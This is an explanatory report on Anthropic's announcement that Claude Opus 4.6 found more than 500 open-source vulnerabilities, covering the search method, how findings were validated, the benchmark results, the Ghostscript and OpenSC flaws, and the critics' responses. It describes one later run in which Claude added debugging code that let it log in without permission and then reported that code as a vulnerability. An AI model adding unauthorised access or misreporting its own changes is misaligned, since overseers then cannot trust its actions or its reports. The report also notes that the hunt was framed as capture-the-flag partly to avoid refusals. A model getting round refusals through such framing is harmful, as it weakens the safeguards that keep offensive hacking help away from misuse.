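# Claude Opus 4.6 and the 500 open-source vulnerabilities announced in February 2026

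## What did Anthropic announce in February 2026?

Claude Opus 4.6 is a large language model, a program that generates text and computer code and can operate other programs. The AI company Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. The same day, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models could do in areas such as hacking, published a blog post titled *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*. In it, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities" in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner does not want.

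The post lists Nicholas Carlini, Keane Lucas and Evyatar Ben Asher as joint first authors, followed by Newton Cheng, Hasnain Lakhani, David Forsythe and Kyla Guru. Anthropic updated the list a day later. The post describes three of the flaws. One was in Ghostscript, which processes PDF files and files in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. The others were in OpenSC, a command-line tool for working with smart card data, and CGIF, a library for processing GIF images. The maintainers of all three projects had already released fixes.

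Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "begun reporting" the rest of the 500 and that their first patches were landing. They did not say how many flaws they had reported or how many the maintainers had fixed. On the day of the announcement, an unspecified share of the 500 was therefore still known only to Anthropic and the outside researchers it had hired to help with checking.

Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4.6 was notably better than its predecessors at finding serious flaws, and that it found them with ordinary tools and without instructions written specially for the task. Some of the flaws were in heavily tested code and had gone unnoticed for decades.

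### Flaws, proofs and fixes

Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A PDF viewer that prints a page slightly crooked is a nuisance, but if a specially built PDF can take over the computer of whoever opens it, the viewer has a vulnerability. The US standards agency NIST has several definitions of "vulnerability", which CERT/CC, a long-established centre for coordinating responses to security flaws, collects in its guide to disclosure. All of them depend on what an attacker could do, so a weakness counts even if nobody has ever attacked it. The number of vulnerabilities therefore doesn't show how many attacks have happened.

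Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption flaws. A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. Operating systems, web browsers and basic utilities are mostly written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep every read and write inside the right block. If the programmer gets this wrong, the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

The best-known case is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, than it can hold. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes one that Carlini later found in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The kernel had set aside 112 bytes for a message that could be as long as 1,056 bytes, so up to 944 bytes could overwrite whatever came next in memory. An overflow often just crashes the program, but an attacker who can choose the extra bytes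 may be able to change what the program does next.

Engineers have used automated tools to find such flaws for years. The main method is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones break it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, a library that encodes and decodes video. Researchers feed it millions of randomly generated video files and watch for crashes.

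Anthropic chose memory corruption largely because a suspected flaw can be checked by running the program on the suspect input. A crash is easy to spot, but a program can also write a few bytes past the end of a buffer and carry on. Testers therefore often add a sanitizer, usually AddressSanitizer, which reports illegal memory access even when nothing visibly goes wrong. A logic error, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, doesn't trigger a crash or a sanitizer report because the program appears to work normally.

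An input that sets off the alarm is a proof of concept, which shows that somebody can trigger the flaw. For Ghostscript, Claude built a file that crashes the program. An exploit is a working attack that gains something for the attacker. When Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude could attack the Firefox browser, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, they required the attack to read and write a file on the target machine, not just cause a crash. Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can be hard, and for some flaws it may be impossible. The February post reported flaws and crashes but no working exploits.

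A zero-day, as the term is used here, is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. An N-day is a flaw that is public and usually patched, but still present on every machine where the update has not been installed. The patch gap is the delay between the release of a fix and its installation on a given system.

Not everyone uses "zero-day" this way. Red Hat, which distributes a commercial version of Linux, notes that the term "is not strictly defined" and advises using it carefully. Some people mean any flaw without a patch, while others mean any flaw that is not yet public. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists other definitions that depend on timing, such as whether an exploit came out before the vendor knew of the flaw or before a fix was ready.

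Once a flaw becomes public, it may receive a CVE, a numbered entry in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that different organizations can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE-2026-40528, which Anthropic (2026) lists on its public dashboard of reported flaws, is a buffer overflow in OpenSC in which the program copied data of any length into a 32-byte block. It is a different flaw from the OpenSC one in the February post. Many real flaws never get an entry, because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing an advisory.

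The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. According to NIST, current versions class scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and scores of 9.0 or above as critical. Version 2 had no critical band and classed everything from 7.0 to 10.0 as high, so older ratings can mislead. Flaws of the same type can differ in severity. The OpenSC buffer overflow just mentioned is rated low, but other buffer overflows can be critical. Carlini and colleagues called all 500 of their flaws high-severity but gave no scores and did not say which scale they used.

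People who find security flaws usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maintainer and publish the details only after a fix is out or an agreed period, commonly 90 days, has passed. Publishing earlier would reveal the flaw to attackers before anyone could patch it. A company can therefore respectably announce 500 flaws and describe only three, though outsiders can't check the rest. Carlini and colleagues added that the 90-day convention might not remain workable given how quickly language models find bugs, and how many.

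### Why open-source libraries, and why their maintainers are busy

A library is code that other programmers build into their own products. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues point out that nearly every major service that handles video relies on the FFmpeg library. A mistake in FFmpeg is therefore a mistake in all of those services. After the library's maintainers release a fix, each product that contains the library needs its own update, and the people running those products have to install it. Anthropic said it started with open source because such software runs everywhere from company systems to critical infrastructure.

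Small teams or volunteers with no security staff run many open-source projects. They have to read each report, reproduce the problem, judge whether it matters, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. A false report can take up much of the same time before anyone discovers it is false.

Language models had made this worse before Anthropic's announcement by letting people produce plausible reports of bugs that do not exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion that lebovic (2026) opened on Anthropic's post blamed a flood of unchecked reports copied from a model, and suggested that this was the real "growing risk" in the post's title.

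On 27 January, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, published twelve newly found vulnerabilities. The company AISLE had found all twelve with its own AI system, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026). That same month, another project was overwhelmed by worthless machine-written reports. Much of the difference lies in whether anyone checks a finding before sending it. Anthropic's post emphasizes this checking, and the word "validated" in its headline sentence means that people as well as software had confirmed each flaw before a maintainer heard of it.

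### What the headlines added

The sentence in the post that gives the 500 figure has "we" as its subject and doesn't name a model, and the surrounding passage refers to "Claude", the name of Anthropic's whole family of models. Since the post opens with Opus 4.6 and keeps returning to it, most readers took the 500 to be that model's work. Anthropic had given the story first to Axios, whose *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* states that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 "previously unknown zero-day vulnerabilities". The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the discussion forum, and TechRadar also credited the model with the full number. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) did too, but hedged with "claims" and "reportedly".

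Anthropic itself soon backed the press version, even if the sentence in its original post was looser. Fifteen days after the post, it launched Claude Code Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and wrote in the announcement that its team had found the 500 "using Claude Opus 4.6". On 6 March, Ben Asher and colleagues called them zero-days, which they defined as flaws unknown to the software's maintainers.

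Anthropic itself used the term "zero-day", putting "0-days" in the post's title. Its definition adds almost nothing to "previously unknown", since every newly discovered flaw is a zero-day until its finder reports it. Many readers, however, associate the word with attacks already under way. VentureBeat compared the 500 with the 75 zero-days that Google's threat analysts had tracked in 2024 and observed that a single model had found more than six times as many. Google's count covered flaws that attackers were already using against real targets, while Anthropic's covered flaws with no reported use in attacks. VentureBeat acknowledged that these were different categories, so the ratio means little.

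Later accounts exaggerated other details too. According to the post, *some* of the flaws had gone undetected for decades. The product announcement omitted that qualifier, and VentureBeat then wrote that all 500 had survived decades of expert review. Security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, covered the news under the title *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026), although the original post was about finding zero-days.

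In the version of *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* now on Fortune's site, Nolan (2026) reports that researchers gave the model the goal of finding flaws in selected software and let it choose the methods. This fits the post, which describes pointing Claude at particular projects. A news aggregator's copy of the article wrongly says that nobody explicitly told the model to look for security flaws and that it flagged them on its own.

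### The stated motive

Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, was the source for that correction. Graham also described the work to Axios as "a race between defenders and attackers" and said Anthropic wanted defenders to have the tools as fast as possible. Graham expected the models to get much better still, and would not be surprised if AI became the main way of securing open-source software.

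The argument is that finding a flaw is the same task whoever does it, so a model that helps a maintainer close a hole can also help a criminal find it. Defenders keep their advantage only if they search first and get the fix installed before someone else finds the same bug. The post calls this opportunity a "window". Anthropic accepted that the ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves attack as well as defence, and announced new monitoring for misuse alongside the results.

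Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the announcement, since it launched Claude Code Security two weeks later. Several people in the Hacker News discussion dismissed the post as an advertisement. Another commenter agreed that it read like marketing but thought the team was sincere and the model was a real improvement for security research. A former vulnerability researcher, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), objected to the mockery and wrote that professionals in the field were taking the news seriously. The researcher argued that finding flaws suits language models unusually well because it relies on known patterns, there is a huge public record of past flaws to learn from, and each guess can be tested by checking whether the software breaks.

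## How did the bug hunt work, from setup to confirmed flaw?

Carlini and colleagues put Claude inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running within a real one, with the latest source code of open-source projects. Claude could use ordinary command-line utilities, Python, fuzzers, and debuggers, which pause a running program so that someone can inspect its memory. The team gave no instructions on how to use these tools and built no custom harness, meaning extra code and instructions that steer a model through a particular task.

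The February post contains little more about the setup, but Carlini filled in much of the rest the following month on a podcast, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). Most of the 500 flaws came from software covered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed widely used open-source projects for years. A library doesn't run on its own, so fuzzing one requires a small test program that passes an input to one part of the library. OSS-Fuzz has a large collection of these programs. Anthropic ran Claude on them in place of a fuzzer and asked for an input that would set off AddressSanitizer.

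Anthropic chose these projects so that nobody could dismiss the results as bugs in random, untested code. Fuzzers had already been running on them for years, so any crash Claude caused was probably one the fuzzers had missed.

The team told Claude in the prompt that it was playing capture-the-flag (CTF), a contest in which players break into deliberately flawed programs. Carlini said they used this wording partly so that the model would not refuse.

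### Read, guess, run, revise

Claude worked as an agent, meaning it issued a command, read the result and chose the next one. It would read source code, guess where the programmer had left out a check, build an input to test the guess and run the program on it. If the sanitizer reported nothing, Claude could change the input or look somewhere else.

Carlini gave checksums as an example of where this helps. Some file formats and network protocols include a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data, and programs reject any input whose checksum is wrong. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random almost never produces a valid one, so it rarely reaches the code behind the check. Claude can read the line that checks it, work out the rest of the input, and then write a few lines of Python to calculate the checksum.

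Mostly, though, Claude read code, and it used the tools less than Carlini would have liked. It was especially clumsy with the debugger. A person types one debugger command and reads the result before typing the next, but the software that ran Claude's commands did not easily allow this. Claude would therefore restart the program each time and rerun all the earlier commands with one more added, which wasted a lot of computing time.

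The same prompt can also lead to a different result each time. Carlini recalled that the team ran Claude about 20 times on each test program, and that in some programs it found a bug in only two of the 20 runs. If each run independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, but 20 runs will all miss it only about 12% of the time.

Before the hunt, Anthropic had found that repeated attempts helped an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, find flaws in real open-source projects. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the projects with one try at each, and in over 33% with 30 tries at each.

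Even 20 runs don't show that a program is free of bugs. Carlini did not claim that the team had found all the bugs in any program they searched, and said they moved on mainly because there was so much other software to look at.

Accounts of Carlini's work often describe a different, later method that Carlini used on the Linux kernel. Carlini started a separate run for each source file that looked interesting, with a hint to look at that file. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* includes a script of this kind, a few lines long. The hint gave Claude a new starting point each time, but Claude could still report a bug in another file.

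### Why memory corruption came first

The team could automate the first round of checking because a sanitizer can confirm memory corruption. Whenever Claude produced an input that seemed to trigger a flaw, software ran it on a second copy of the program in a separate virtual machine. The candidate passed if AddressSanitizer also reported an error there. The result therefore did not depend on Claude's explanation or on any changes Claude had made to its own copy.

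This choice also limits what readers can conclude from the 500 vulnerabilities. A search built around sanitizer reports will find few login bypasses or leaked passwords, however good the model is at finding them. Carlini's team later looked for flaws that sanitizers don't detect, and Opus 4.6 found a critical one in Ghost, a popular web publishing system. Carlini had to rely on a second copy of Claude to check the first copy's findings for these flaws, and then reviewed each serious report by hand.

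### The filters, and what got past them

The sanitizer check removes flaws that the model made up, but it doesn't show whether a crash matters. Many of the crashes came from reading a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), which usually just stops the program.

The OSS-Fuzz test programs also produced false positives. Some crashes could not happen in practice because the test program called a library function in a way that no real application would. Some test programs had bugs of their own, and Claude would report the same one repeatedly. In tests of JavaScript engines, which run the code in web pages, Claude sometimes wrote input that broke out of the piece of text meant to contain it and crashed the surrounding test program. The sanitizer then reported a real crash that was not caused by a flaw in the engine.

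Next, Claude critiqued the remaining crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. With 20 runs on each test program, the same bug was bound to come up more than once. Carlini and colleagues did not explain how the critique worked, but Carlini later described a similar step in the search for flaws in web publishing systems. In that search, a new copy of Claude received each report as if a stranger had sent it and tried to reproduce the flaw on a clean installation.

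The most common false report in that search described a flaw that Claude had introduced itself. Early in a long session, Claude would add debugging code that let it log in without permission. After hours of work, the record of this change could drop out of the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. Claude would later find the code and report it as a vulnerability. The second copy rejected the report because its clean installation didn't contain the code.

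Both copies are the same model, however, so neither may catch a misunderstanding they share. The ranking is also only an estimate. In the later search, Carlini had the checking copy give each report a CVSS severity score. He called these scores "fake", but found them good enough for deciding which reports to read first.

The last step was human review. In the first round, Anthropic's own security researchers validated every flaw and wrote the patches by hand. A researcher can tell whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the real program, which neither the sanitizer nor the test program shows. Writing the patch is a further check, because it is hard to fix a bug without understanding its cause.

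As the number of findings grew, Anthropic brought in outside researchers to help with both jobs. The post does not name them or give their number. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, the company was using six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainer. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. It now also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them, so the validation described in February does not apply to everything it has reported since.

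Human reviewers can still miss things that only the maintainer knows, such as that a bug has already been reported or that the code was never meant to be safe against hostile input. Anthropic's dashboard counts both kinds of bug as true positives, meaning candidates that a reviewer has confirmed as real.

The team designed this strict process to keep false reports away from maintainers. It probably also threw out some real flaws, particularly ones that Claude suspected but could not trigger, though Anthropic has not estimated how many.

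### How much help did "out of the box" include?

Anthropic described the hunt as a test of Claude's "out-of-the-box" abilities, which is fair as far as the instructions go. Teams that search for bugs with language models often write elaborate harnesses that tell the model what to look for and in what order, but Anthropic did not.

Carlini gave two reasons for keeping the harness simple. Anthropic mainly wants to know what its models can do, and a clever harness makes that harder to see. Harnesses also go out of date quickly. One that Carlini wrote in late 2024 let a model edit only six files and run only three commands, because models given more freedom would wreck the machine. Those rules got in the way of newer models, which tried to start jobs in the background so they could read code while they waited. Carlini thought a better harness would probably have found more bugs in the February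 hunt, but expected a new model to arrive before that harness was finished.

Still, Claude had plenty of help, and somebody who just gives it a folder of source code and asks for vulnerabilities will not get 500 confirmed flaws. Other people had spent years writing and improving the OSS-Fuzz test programs, which are themselves a kind of harness. They gave Claude software that was ready to run, with the sanitizer built in and an entry point that a programmer had picked as worth testing. Anthropic added about 20 runs per program, an automatic check and a staff of security researchers.

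Opus 4.6 may also have had some practice at this task before the bug hunt. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they relied solely on the general abilities of modern language models. But in October 2025, Anthropic said that a small research team had worked on making Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities, while avoiding training that clearly favoured attackers, such as practice in writing malware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks, also mentions continuing work on skills useful for defence.

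The most important figures missing from Anthropic's post are the number of projects searched, the number of candidates Claude produced, the share that reviewers rejected and the cost of the hunt. Without them, it is hard to judge how efficient the method was. If the 500 real flaws came from 50,000 candidates rather than 600, the result would be much less impressive but still useful, and most of the work would have gone into sorting.

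Carlini said only that some of the work had cost "lots". Anthropic staff do not pay to use the model, so he had little reason to economize. The closest public figure is Anthropic's for Sonnet 4.5, about $45 for 30 attempts at reproducing one known flaw. At that price, 20 runs on one test program would cost $30. The real figure was probably higher, since Anthropic charges more for its Opus models and Claude had no description of a flaw to start from. The total can't be estimated from this because the number of test programs the team used isn't public.

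### From October 2025 to February 2026

The hunt began well before Opus 4.6 came out. On 3 October 2025, Anthropic announced that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and that defenders should start using it at once. Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws discovered from 1 November 2025 onward, but that may only be a convenient date to count from, and the search didn't necessarily start that day.

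The first firm date for any of the three flaws in the February post is 18 December 2025, which Anthropic's dashboard page *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026) gives as the discovery date of the CGIF flaw. The page's title contains the label "cgif_fuzzer", which looks like the name of an OSS-Fuzz test program and so fits Carlini's account of where the flaws came from. Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 January 2026, and the maintainer released a fix the same day, 17 days before Opus 4.6 became public.

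This is not suspicious in itself, because AI companies test unfinished models for weeks or months before release, and Carlini confirmed that the team gets new models a little early. The strongest Claude model publicly available in December was Opus 4.5, released in late November. Either that model or an early version of Opus 4.6 could have found the CGIF flaw.

On the CGIF page, however, Anthropic credits Claude Mythos Preview rather than either of them. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic announced this more powerful model on 7 April 2026 and offered it to only a few large technology companies. The credit is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. In the dashboard's original opening, Anthropic wrote that it had begun looking for open-source flaws with an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, about two months after the CGIF discovery.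 The current opening gives no date. Carlini also said in March that the team had been using the production model available to everyone.

The most likely explanation is that the label is wrong. Anthropic created the record for the CGIF flaw on 29 March 2026, more than three months after the discovery, when Mythos Preview was already in use. The page has at least one other problem, since it lists the flaw as never reproduced, while the February post describes a working proof of concept. It is also possible that someone at Anthropic tried a very early Mythos model in December and that the dashboard's original opening was wrong.

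For each flaw on the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the flaw's details. The details for the CGIF flaw include the date of discovery but not the name of the model. Anthropic sealed them with the hash only on 8 May 2026, so they aren't independent evidence of what happened in December. The January fix is better evidence, because anyone can look it up in CGIF's public code repository.

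For the other flaws, Anthropic's clearest statement came on 20 February, when it said its team had found the 500 using Opus 4.6. Carlini's account makes this a little doubtful. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini called the 500 the result of "a somewhat old project" and said that models had become much better since. That would be a strange way to describe work done with Opus 4.6, which had been out for six weeks and was still Anthropic's best generally available model. It makes more sense if much of the work used Opus 4.5 or unfinished versions of Opus 4.6. Carlini also called Opus 4.5 the bigger leap of the two. In a talk earlier that year, summarized in harryf's *Nicholas Carlini*, Carlini said that models more than about six months old almost never found bugs like these.

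Claude models found the flaws, including at least one before Opus 4.6 was public, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 500 each model found. The total is therefore not a measure of how much better Opus 4.6 was than Opus 4.5. To compare them, Anthropic would have had to run the same search with both models and publish both results.

Other people rely on the labels too. I've done some things' *Will It Mythos?* (2026) describes a test of whether cheaper models can find the same bugs as Mythos. The blogger took nine flaws from the dashboard, believing Mythos had found them all. If some of the labels are wrong, the test may partly be comparing older models with themselves.

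### What the benchmarks measured

Anthropic compared its models on two public tests of hacking skill and published the results in the system card on the day of the announcement.

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from four capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 37 of them and left out three because of technical problems and lack of time. Claude had a code editor, a command line and a standard collection of hacking tools, and made 30 attempts at each puzzle. CyberGym, which is closer to the bug hunt, has 1,507 tasks based on flaws already found in real open-source software. Claude got a general description of each flaw and had one attempt to reproduce it.

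| Model | Cybench, average success per attempt | CyberGym, success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 66.6% |

Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench puzzle at least once in its 30 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests had become too easy to track further progress. But on Anthropic's wider set of capture-the-flag challenges, the model solved only five of the seven that involved breaking into flawed programs on a remote server, and it failed at many of the hardest tasks.

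These scores are good evidence that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5, but neither counts false alarms, and they don't measure quite what the hunt required. A CyberGym task gives the model a rough description of an existing flaw, while in the hunt Claude had to find out whether the code had a flaw at all.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.6 for a week before its release. According to Anthropic, the center found new vulnerabilities in both open-source and commercial software. Anthropic did not say how many or name the programs. This is still useful evidence that people outside the company could find new flaws with the model, though it doesn't confirm any of the 500.

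Both benchmarks are now largely outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic reran 35 of the Cybench puzzles, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the Mythos system card. Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym. When scores are this close to the maximum, real differences between models can be hard to see. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this was one reason people at first underestimated the gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

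CyberGym lasted longer than Cybench. Endor Labs, a security company, noted that CyberGym was still in Anthropic's launch chart for Claude Fable 5 in June. For the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic emphasized newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which require a model to build working attacks. These newer tests are still hard. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, its specialized security model, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym (Radar Digital, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026).

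## How were the Ghostscript and OpenSC flaws found, and were they dangerous?

According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude first ran a fuzzer on Ghostscript and OpenSC and then read through their code, but neither method produced significant results. It made progress only when it narrowed the search. In Ghostscript, it looked for a mistake that the developers had already fixed somewhere else. In OpenSC, it looked for functions that C programmers often misuse.

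Researchers have long used both methods. Some outsiders doubted that Claude had found a new vulnerability in either program.

### An old repair in Ghostscript

Ghostscript's developers keep their code in Git, which saves each change as a "commit" with a short message about its purpose. Claude went through this public history, found a commit that looked relevant to security, and saw that it added a bounds check, a test that keeps a program inside the block of memory it is meant to use.

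The check was in code that handles fonts, specifically Type 1 fonts, according to the security company Rescana. Type 1 is an old format that PostScript and PDF files can carry inside them. It stores each letter as a tiny program that puts numbers on a list, called a stack, and then gives drawing commands that use them up. One command for drawing a curve needs six numbers. If a malicious font supplies only two, Ghostscript has to detect that four are missing. Without a check, it could count backwards past the start of the list and use whatever is in memory there. This is called an underflow, and SC Media describes the flaw Claude found as a stack buffer underflow.

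An old fix is a useful clue because many parts of a program may call the same function. If the function relies on its callers to check that the list holds enough numbers, a developer responding to a crash report may add the check only in the part that crashed. Any other part that calls the function without checking still has the bug. Claude searched for the function's other callers, found one that seemed to lack the check, and built a file that crashed Ghostscript.

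Ghostscript has long had this kind of problem. A commit quoted in its public bug tracker shows that the developer Chris Liddell added some lower bounds checks for the Type 1 stack in June 2013. In *ghostscript-9.22*, hanno (2018) reported that a 704-byte PDF could make the code for the related Type 2 fonts read memory below its stack. Claude may have studied a different fix.

A user later traced a crash with Yu Mincho, a Japanese font, to the 2013 commit, which suggests why developers don't just add checks everywhere. A new check has to stop malicious fonts without breaking the unusual but harmless ones that people already use.

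In April 2026, after Claude's discovery in the February hunt, the security firm Trail of Bits reported six more memory flaws to Ghostscript on Anthropic's behalf, two of them in the Type 2 font code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding them and dates the patch to 21 May, 46 days after the report.

### Had somebody already fixed it?

In a Mastodon post, *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, the security journalist Dan Goodin asked whether anyone had confirmed that the flaws were new and serious. A user called rootwyrm replied that the Ghostscript flaw was neither. According to rootwyrm, Claude had found a commit that fixed a known vulnerability, CVE-2024-46956 (CVSS score 7.8), and Anthropic was taking credit for the discovery.

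This misreads the post. Another user, leberschnitzel, pointed out in Goodin's thread that Anthropic claimed the mistake fixed by the old commit was still there in another place, not that it had found the original flaw. Goodin accepted the correction.

Ghostscript's records support Anthropic here. Two weeks after the announcement, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026) listed the commits that appeared to fix the three flaws. The Ghostscript commit refers to bug 709080, which the developers had not made public. The tracker numbers bugs in order, and bug 708241 dates from 9 January 2025, so bug 709080 must be later and is very unlikely to be the report behind a CVE from 2024.

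rootwyrm also seems to have chosen CVE-2024-46956 partly because the word "fonts" appears in the title of a database entry for it. There, the word is just part of the name of a software package, ghostscript-tools-fonts. Rescana connected the flaw to a different old entry, CVE-2024-29510, but a correction on its own page explains that this one concerns a printer component. Anthropic could have prevented much of this confusion by linking to the fix.

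Other critics thought the discovery was real but easy. A commenter in lebovic's Hacker News discussion wrote that applying an old fix to a new location did not look too difficult. The computer scientist David Chisnall made the same point more usefully in Goodin's thread, noting that people have been searching for variations on known bugs for years. The tool Coccinelle lets a programmer describe a faulty pattern and its correction, then finds similar code elsewhere. The OpenBSD operating system has a policy that anyone who finds a security bug should look for similar ones and fix them all.

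But few projects do this, because it takes so much skilled work. Another user in the thread, bertdriehuis, had read the same part of a network management program several times, looking for one type of error, and still missed several cases. Chisnall thought language models suited the job. A model could find code that resembles the version before a fix, apply the same fix, and then use a fuzzer to look for an input that triggers the new check. Chisnall expected this to use a lot of computing power but cost less than having a person do it.

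Claude used a similar method in Ghostscript. The discovery is therefore modest as security research, but it is good evidence that a model can do a tedious job developers usually skip.

### How serious was the Ghostscript flaw?

The Ghostscript flaw was almost certainly real, since Claude produced a file that crashed the program and the developers changed the code. An attacker could exploit it just by getting Ghostscript to process a malicious file. People often open PDFs from strangers, and some websites and print servers automatically run Ghostscript on documents that users send them.

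It is less clear how much damage an attacker could do. A crash may only stop one print job. The consequences can be much worse if the attacker can control what the program reads or writes outside the list, as has happened before in Ghostscript's font code. In January 2025, zhutyra reported a flaw that let an attacker run commands on the machine, and attached an exploit (*Buffer overflow during serialization of DollarBlend in font*, 2025). Ghostscript had stored a length in a number type that usually can't go above 65,535, so it could treat longer data as much shorter than it was. GCVE's *CVE-2025-27830* (2025) lists version 10.05.0 as the fix.

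This difference can decide whether a flaw counts as high-severity. Under CVSS 3.1, a malicious file that only crashes the program of the person who opens it typically scores 5.5 (medium), while one that lets the attacker take full control typically scores 7.8 (high). Goodin suggested that the 7.8 for CVE-2024-46956 supported Anthropic's label, but that score belongs to a different flaw. Anthropic described only a crash for the Ghostscript flaw, and Axios reported that the 500 included both flaws that could crash a system and flaws that could corrupt memory. The Ghostscript flaw may well be high-severity, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

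Most Ghostscript users did not yet have the fix when Anthropic announced the flaw. Anthropic's post describes all three flaws as patched, but for Ghostscript and OpenSC this meant only that the developers had changed the public source code. On 20 February, Malcolm found that the latest Ghostscript release was 10.06.0, from September 2025, which did not contain the fix. The fix most likely reached users in version 10.07.0, which Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now includes. In the meantime, anyone could read the code change and Anthropic's description of how Claude had found the flaw.

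### Dangerous functions in OpenSC

For OpenSC, Claude searched the code for functions that often cause trouble, including strrchr and strcat (The Hacker News, 2026). Strrchr finds the last place where a character appears in a piece of text, and strcat joins two pieces of text. Claude soon found a place where OpenSC called strcat several times in a row.

strcat is dangerous because it doesn't check whether the result will fit. Here is a made-up example in C:

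```c
char label[16] = "card:";
strcat(label, reader);
strcat(label, "/");
strcat(label, file);
```

The first line sets aside 16 bytes and puts five characters into them. The other lines add the name of a card reader, a slash and a file name. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, which leaves room for 15 characters. If the reader is called "reader01" and the file "keys", the combined text has 18 characters and needs 19 bytes. strcat writes them anyway, and the last three bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

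The same four lines would be safe if, for example, an earlier part of the program rejected any name longer than four characters, because the label would then never need more than 15 bytes. To tell whether the calls to strcat are safe, a reviewer has to trace each piece of text back to its source and work out how long it can get.

Critics mocked this part of Anthropic's post. One Hacker News commenter asked whether searching for strcat was really the "forefront of cybersecurity", a phrase from the post. In Goodin's thread, the user fritzadalis thought existing scanners should have found the problem. Searching for strcat is indeed trivial, and many scanners warn about every use of it, including the safe ones. But developers then have to work out which warnings matter, and those who have seen enough false alarms may stop looking. If Claude can reliably tell dangerous calls from safe ones, it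 adds something a text search does not.

Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had rarely reached the vulnerable line in OpenSC, and attributed this to the number of conditions an input has to meet first. Suppose a line sits behind four independent checks, and one random input in 100 passes each. Only one input in 100 million would pass all four. Modern fuzzers do better because they keep the inputs that get furthest and build on them, but a long series of conditions still slows them down. Even an input that reaches the line won't reveal the bug unless the text is also long enough to overflow the buffer.

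These statistics explain how a real flaw could have survived years of fuzzing, but they don't show that there was one, because harmless code wouldn't have caused crashes either.

### Could anyone exploit it?

The Mastodon user reverseics analysed the code for one of the two flaws and concluded that it did not appear to contain a vulnerability. The user agreed that the code used "unsafe" functions but could not find a way to exploit them. In Goodin's thread, reverseics called this the first flaw in Anthropic's post, which would be the one in Ghostscript, but the remark about unsafe functions fits OpenSC much better.

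Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, raised a different doubt in *Re: OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues* (2026), a reply to Malcolm on oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Schwartz quoted the explanation in OpenSC's pull request 3554, a proposed change that developers can discuss before accepting it. The explanation began, "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. The pull request proposed switching to the "safe" function strlcat, and the quotation marks around "safe" are in the original.

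Schwartz took this to mean that the maintainers thought the change was pointless and made it only to stop the flood of automated security reports.

The replacement prevents an overflow if the programmer uses it correctly. As The Open Group's *strlcat, strlcpy* explains, the programmer gives strlcat the size of the whole block of memory, and it stops when the block is full. In the example above, the label would become "card:reader01/k", which is wrong but does not damage anything else.

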